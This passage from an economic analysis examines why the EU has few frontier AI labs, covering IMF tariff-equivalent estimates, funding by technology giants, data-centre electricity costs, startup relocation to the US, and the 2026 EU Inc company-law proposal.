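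The US also has 50 company laws, one for each state. This does little harm, because a startup can incorporate in Delaware wherever it operates. Most venture-backed companies do, so investors and their lawyers need to know only one state's law. Europe has no such default, which matters more than the differences between its national laws.

A large home market isn't essential for a company that can reach the American one. Israel has about ten million people and one of the world's highest rates of venture investment relative to GDP. Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, and its AI companies still raise far more than the EU's relative to GDP. Companies in both countries tend to sell to Americans early, which also gives them a reason to move to the United States.

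### What does a 110% tariff between neighbours mean?

In its *Regional Economic Outlook* for Europe of October 2024, the IMF estimated that barriers between European countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services, compared with about 15% on goods traded between American states. Draghi and many others have since cited the European figures as proof that Europe has put tariffs on itself.

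Nobody charges these tariffs. Economists infer them from how much less countries trade with each other than with themselves. For two countries of equal size, the simplest version of the calculation is:

tariff equivalent = (purchases at home ÷ purchases from the other country)^(1/ε) − 1

Here ε measures how strongly buyers react to prices. Suppose that French people buy nine times as much from French companies as from German ones. If ε is 5, the barrier is equivalent to a 55% tariff, because 9^(1/5) is about 1.55. If ε is 3, the equivalent tariff is 108%, and if ε is 8, it is 32%. The result depends heavily on ε, which economists have to estimate separately and which differs between products.

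The method also treats everything that makes people buy at home as a barrier. Some of that is law, such as a rule that keeps out foreign architects. Much of the rest is language, habit, taste, or the distance people would have to travel for services such as haircuts. Legislation could not remove the whole 110%, so the figure is a poor guide to what reform would achieve. Comparing Europe with the American states is more useful because the method has similar faults in both places, although the American states share a language. An average over all goods and services is also a poor guide to barriers for AI software, which customers can buy online.

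The claim that fragmentation matters for startups rests mostly on reasoning about fixed costs and on what founders report. Both are fairly persuasive, but neither is enough to estimate how much fragmentation costs. Better evidence would come from companies that entered a second country after its rules changed.

### Who pays for frontier models?

OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 round. EU venture funds raised about $130 billion in total from 2013 through 2023. American venture funds raised $924 billion over the same period, an average of $84 billion a year, so even they could not have financed the OpenAI round from an average year's fundraising.

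Most of the money pledged to OpenAI came from Amazon, which pledged up to $50 billion, some of it on conditions, and from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which pledged $30 billion each. Microsoft had earlier invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested heavily in its competitor Anthropic. Google and Meta also pay for their own models out of advertising profits.

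The chip and cloud computing companies that invest in AI labs can take risks that a pension fund can't. They earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and the labs they invest in often become their customers, so they still get some revenue from those labs even if the shares become worthless.

Europe has few companies like this. Its largest mostly make drugs, luxury goods, cars and machinery. One exception is ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips. It supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral, the French AI developer, raised in September 2025. American venture firms (Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst) had led Mistral's three earlier rounds.

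Even Mistral's record funding round was less than 3% of the size of OpenAI's. American investors were willing to fund Mistral, a Paris company subject to the GDPR and French labour law, within weeks of its founding, but they put far more into the leading companies. OpenAI started in 2015 and Mistral in 2023, and investors who want to back the best model have little reason to choose a company that is years behind.

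Europe lacks frontier AI labs largely because it lacks technology giants to fund them. It failed to build its own Google in the 2000s, before the GDPR or the AI Act existed, and so had no one to fund a lab like OpenAI. London's DeepMind, founded in 2010, became a leading lab only after Google bought it in 2014 and paid for its computers.

### Electricity and data centres

Draghi reported that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This raises the total cost of an AI data centre by much less, because electricity is a small part of it. Suppose a data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt costs $40 billion, mostly for chips, and the owner spreads this over five years, or $8 billion a year. At full power, it uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. That costs about $0.6 billion at an American price of $70 per megawatt-hour, and $1.5 billion at two and a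 half times that price. The European data centre would then cost about 11% more overall.

An 11% difference can determine where a developer builds, but it can't explain a 12-to-one gap in investment. The wait for a grid connection is probably a bigger problem. In established hubs such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, a new data centre may wait years, while the chips it was going to use become outdated. American developers also face queues, though many have avoided them by building their own gas power plants. France has a surplus of nuclear power, which makes it one of the better places in Europe to build.

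Electricity affects where data centres are built more than where labs are based. A developer in Paris can rent computers in Texas, and an American developer can train its models in Norway. Europe loses construction work and some control when the computers are abroad, but cheap electricity alone would not give it a frontier lab.

### How many startups move to the United States?

Most successful startups founded in the EU stay there. In the European Investment Bank's sample, 15% of those founded in the EU had moved, compared with 9% of those founded in the US. About 12% of the EU-founded startups had left the EU, mostly for American cities such as San Francisco, New York and Boston. Roughly half of all moves consisted of opening a second headquarters. The share was higher, at 27%, in Draghi's count, which covered only companies that had reached $1 billion.

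Founders mostly say they would move for funding and support, but the timing of moves only partly fits this. Companies tend to move about a year after a funding round, usually their first or second large one, and raise the next a year or two after moving. Investors therefore don't seem to require companies to move before funding them, although some do insist on a foreign parent company. The American accelerator Y Combinator, for example, has long required European founders to have a parent company in the US or another approved country outside the EU.

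Of the EU companies that moved, 30% also found a buyer, and in 73% of those cases the move and the sale happened in the same year. Some moves are therefore really sales, with about a fifth coinciding with a takeover. Companies that moved were also more likely to list on a stock exchange, at 32% compared with 23%. This doesn't prove that moving helped, because the most promising companies have the most to gain from an American market and the best chance of being welcomed there.

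### EU Inc

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a European alternative to incorporating in Delaware. *Commission presents proposal for EU Inc* (European Commission, 2026) describes an optional company form that founders could register online in any member state within 48 hours, for less than €100 and with no minimum capital. They could issue shares with different voting rights and transfer shares without a notary. Innovative startups would also get a simpler insolvency procedure, so that founders can close a failed company quickly and start again.

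The rule on stock options may matter most for AI startups, which compete with American companies for engineers. In some countries, employees owe tax when they turn options into shares, before they have the cash to pay it. Under the proposal, an EU Inc could run one stock option plan for its staff across the EU, and employees would pay tax only when they sell their shares.

EU Inc would leave most of the Lyon startup's problems in Munich unsolved. The startup would still have to deal with German dismissal law, social insurance and taxes, since the proposal doesn't change national labour law and the Commission is pursuing tax changes separately. Delaware has a specialist court whose rulings investors can predict, but disputes about an EU Inc would go to national courts. The Commission only asks countries to consider setting up specialised ones.

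Earlier attempts show how such plans can fail. The European Company, a legal form available since 2004, requires €120,000 in capital and leaves so much to national law that its rules differ from country to country. In 2008 the Commission proposed a simpler form for small companies, but later dropped it because governments could not agree on issues including workers' seats on company boards.

The same two problems have returned. In the Council position they adopted on 23 October 2026, the member states kept the 48-hour limit and the €100 maximum, and left the form voluntary (Oren, 2026, *EU Moves to Create a Single Corporate Framework to Boost European Startups*). But they dropped the central EU register, which startup advocates consider essential (EconoTimes, 2026, *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc*). A week earlier, the people who first campaigned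 for EU Inc had warned that the negotiations had gutted it (Tech.eu, 2026, *EU Inc*). Without a central register, investors would have to rely on 27 national ones, so an EU Inc from Lisbon might still feel foreign to an investor in Stockholm.

The other problem is workers' rights. Dismissal and pay would follow the law of the country where people work, so the startup's staff in Munich would keep their German protections on both. But the proposal applies the rules of the country where the company registers to workers' seats on the board. German companies with more than 500 employees must give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory board, and those with more than 2,000 must give them half. A company registered in a country with no such requirement could grow past those thresholds in Germany without giving workers any seats.

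The unions' worry is therefore reasonable, although companies can already avoid the German rules by using another country's legal form. Startups are hardly affected, because they have too few employees for the rules to apply. But the proposal is open to companies of every size, so one compromise would be to make companies above a certain size follow the board rules of the country where most of their staff work.

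The Commission wanted a deal on EU Inc by the end of 2026. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that the plan had stalled in the European Parliament by late October, as political parties and unions warned that it would weaken workers' rights. It also reported that adoption in 2026 would be difficult. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a final text, so founders cannot use EU Inc yet.
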